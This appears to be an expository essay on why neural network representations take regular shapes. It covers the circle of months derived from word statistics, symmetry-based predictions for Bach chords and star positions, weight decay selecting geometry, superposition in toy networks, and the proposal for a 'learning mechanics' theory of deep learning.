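Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ is the overall probability of word i. The entry is positive if the two words occur close together more often than they would by chance. The patterns are the table's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, so that every number changes by the same factor, the *eigenvalue*. The embeddings consist of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

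Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so January and February have the same entry as November and December. C(d) denotes the entry for two months d places apart, counted round the year. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a *circulant matrix*.

Now take the list whose jth number is cos(2πkj/12), for some whole number k. Multiplying row i of the table by this list gives

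Σ C(d) cos(2πk(i + d)/12) = [Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)] × cos(2πki/12),

where d runs over all twelve shifts. The sine terms that would normally appear on the right cancel, because d months forwards and d months backwards have the same entry. The result is the original list times a constant, so the list is an eigenvector, and the expression in square brackets is its eigenvalue. The same is true of the sines. Plotting each month's cosine against its sine for k = 1 puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order.

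Suppose C(d) is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The eigenvalues for k = 1, 2 and 3 are then 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. The largest circle therefore goes round once a year, and the next, with 0.70 times its radius, goes round twice. The eigenvalue for k = 0 is larger still, but its pattern gives every month the same number, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average. A plot of the two strongest remaining directions shows a plain circle, and further directions add ripples.

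By the same reasoning, historical years should form an open curve, because the last year doesn't lead back to the first. For places on a map, the strongest patterns vary slowly from one region to the next. Karkada and colleagues found that these predictions agreed well with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of a large language model.

### Deleting the months' shared sentences

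One might expect the circle to vanish if no two months ever occurred together. Karkada and colleagues removed all such co-occurrences from a table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.)

The circle remains because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". The eigenvalues of the seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of such words, while the deletion affects only the entries for pairs of months. In a further test, a few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

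These experiments change the supposed cause and check the effect, so they are good evidence about word embeddings. For large language models, the only evidence is that the measured shapes match the predicted ones. The theory also gives each word a single fixed position, whereas in a language model a word's position changes with context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain.

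Word statistics can account for a circle at the word "August", but they don't explain how a model calculates with months. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does the addition using other circles, which represent ordinary numbers. Karkada and colleagues therefore describe two research programmes, one to predict how such shapes arise and another to find out how a model combines them.

### Bach's chords and the night sky

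*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the derivation to other symmetries. One example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Transposing a chord moves all its notes by the same interval, and inverting it swaps major and minor. A table of statistics for pairs of chords has 19 free numbers instead of 300 when constrained to have both symmetries, yet it accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the table measured from the chorales.

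The theory predicts the possible patterns from these symmetries, and the counts determine which is strongest. For Bach, the strongest pattern is the circle of fifths, the standard arrangement in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. The predicted and measured positions of the chords have an average cosine of 0.98. But the real discovery is the symmetry in Bach's music, because the measured positions come from the same table as the prediction, and a symmetric table almost guarantees a close match.

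Their other new example involves a riskier prediction. Researchers had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, there should also be finer patterns, the spherical equivalents of the circles that go round two or three times a year. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the expected order in five of seven models.

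The evidence that the text produces the sphere is weaker. The similarities were calculated from the models' own representations, so the match shows that the representations are symmetric but not that the text made them so. Word counts from four astronomy books also produced a rough sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. But these books were chosen from 24 because objects close together in the sky tended to occur close together in their text, which favours the result, though it doesn't guarantee it. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such tendency, so the sphere may depend on a small, specialised part of the training text.

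### How small weights select a shape

Data statistics alone can't determine the shape, because networks that compute the same function can have different representations. Theiss and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the range of possible geometries widens as the network gains units. With enough units, the limits of this range no longer depend on the function. If the test inputs are few compared with their dimension, the network's table of similarities can correlate almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen table. Parameter symmetries therefore don't determine the shape, and something else has to select it.

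A preference for small weights can tie a network's geometry to the function it computes. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the length w of its incoming weights and its outgoing weight a, but not their product or the network's function. For a product of 4, w = 1 and a = 4 give a total squared weight of 17, while w = a = 2 gives only 8. The total is always smallest when the two are equal, so in the networks with the smallest weights, the function fixes how strongly each unit appears in the representation.

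Under the conditions of Theiss and colleagues' theorem, this geometry also doesn't depend on the number of units in the network. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks. Where it applies, it adds to the geometric explanation by giving a reason why the shape should reflect what the network computes.

### More features than dimensions

A simplex of C points needs C − 1 dimensions. Language models often have to represent more properties of a text, or *features*, than a layer has dimensions, so the features must share directions. Researchers call this *superposition*. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, analyse the shapes it produces in a toy network that compresses 1,024 features into between 16 and 512 dimensions and then tries to recover them. Each feature i has an arrow Wᵢ in the smaller space, and its share of a dimension is

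Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Their illustration represents five features in three dimensions: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. The first three are arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, so each has a share of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis, with a share of 1/2 each. The shares add up to 3, so they use all three dimensions. By contrast, two arrows in a plane 60° apart have shares of 0.8 each, which leaves 0.4 of a dimension unused.

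The shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions in use. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the shares reach this limit, the features split into groups at right angles to one another, and each group spreads evenly over its own directions. This accounts for the triangles, other polygons and more complicated regular figures that appeared in earlier experiments on toy networks.

In 3,200 training runs, the total came close to the limit, with small shortfalls when features were rarely active. The theorem derives the regular shapes from this observation that training fills the space. Ivanov and colleagues have checked this only in toy networks, so language models may arrange their features differently.

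The toy network's features are unrelated by construction, yet they can still form a triangle. In real networks, the circle of months reflects the calendar, but another regular figure might reflect only a shortage of space. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish these two reasons why features share directions. Researchers would have to examine the data as well as the shape to learn which one applies.

### A mechanics of learning

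Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a general theory of training is beginning to emerge. They call it *learning mechanics*, after the branches of physics that describe motion, and point to five bodies of work:

- **Solvable cases**, such as deep linear networks, in which mathematicians can calculate the whole course of learning.
- **Limits**, such as infinitely wide networks, which are often simpler than finite ones.
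- **Empirical laws**, such as *scaling laws*, which relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data.
- **Theories of training settings**, which separate the effects of the learning rate and similar choices from the rest of training.
- **Universal behaviour**, including similar representations in networks with different architectures.

The theory is meant to make predictions that experiments could disprove, about averages and other broad statistics rather than worst cases such as Gharesifard's limit on label changes. The derivation of the months' circle fits this aim well, and Dhruva Karkada is one of the 14 researchers who made the proposal and argued for it.

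Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect the two fields to help each other. A theory of training could explain how mechanisms form and make the assumptions behind interpretability more precise, while interpretability would supply phenomena for the theory to explain.

Sceptics can accept all five bodies of work and still doubt the title's claim. Most of the results explain regularities that experimenters already knew about. The clearest practical success is a set of rules for transferring settings such as the learning rate from small networks to large ones, and engineers could have found similar rules by experiment. Even a mature learning mechanics would not identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so an auditor would still have to examine the network itself. The evidence more strongly supports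 the forecast that there will be some theory of training than the forecast that the theory will be broad or useful.

Another objection is that a theory should begin with data, because networks learn whatever structure their data contain. The circle of months supports this view, since nobody could derive it from the architecture and training algorithm alone. Neural collapse counts against it, because the simplified model that produces the collapse contains no images. Simon and colleagues reply that theories of data and of training would complement each other. Their position is more convincing even for the months, because the text supplies the symmetry and the learning rule turns the strongest patterns into directions.

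### A part, a rival or a language?

In a word embedding model with enough dimensions, the products of the embeddings essentially reproduce the table of word statistics. The circle then contains the same information about the months as the table, and "circle" is a convenient description of the table's symmetry. In a language model, moving a representation along the circle also changes the answer, so the position on the circle is an intermediate step between the text and the model's behaviour. Geometry is therefore part of the explanation of that behaviour, and the word statistics help explain why the circle arises.

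Some other questions can be answered without geometry. A scaling law, for example, can predict a larger network's loss from its number of parameters and training examples. For someone who wants to know how well that network will perform, there is a reason to measure shapes only if they improve on the scaling law's prediction.
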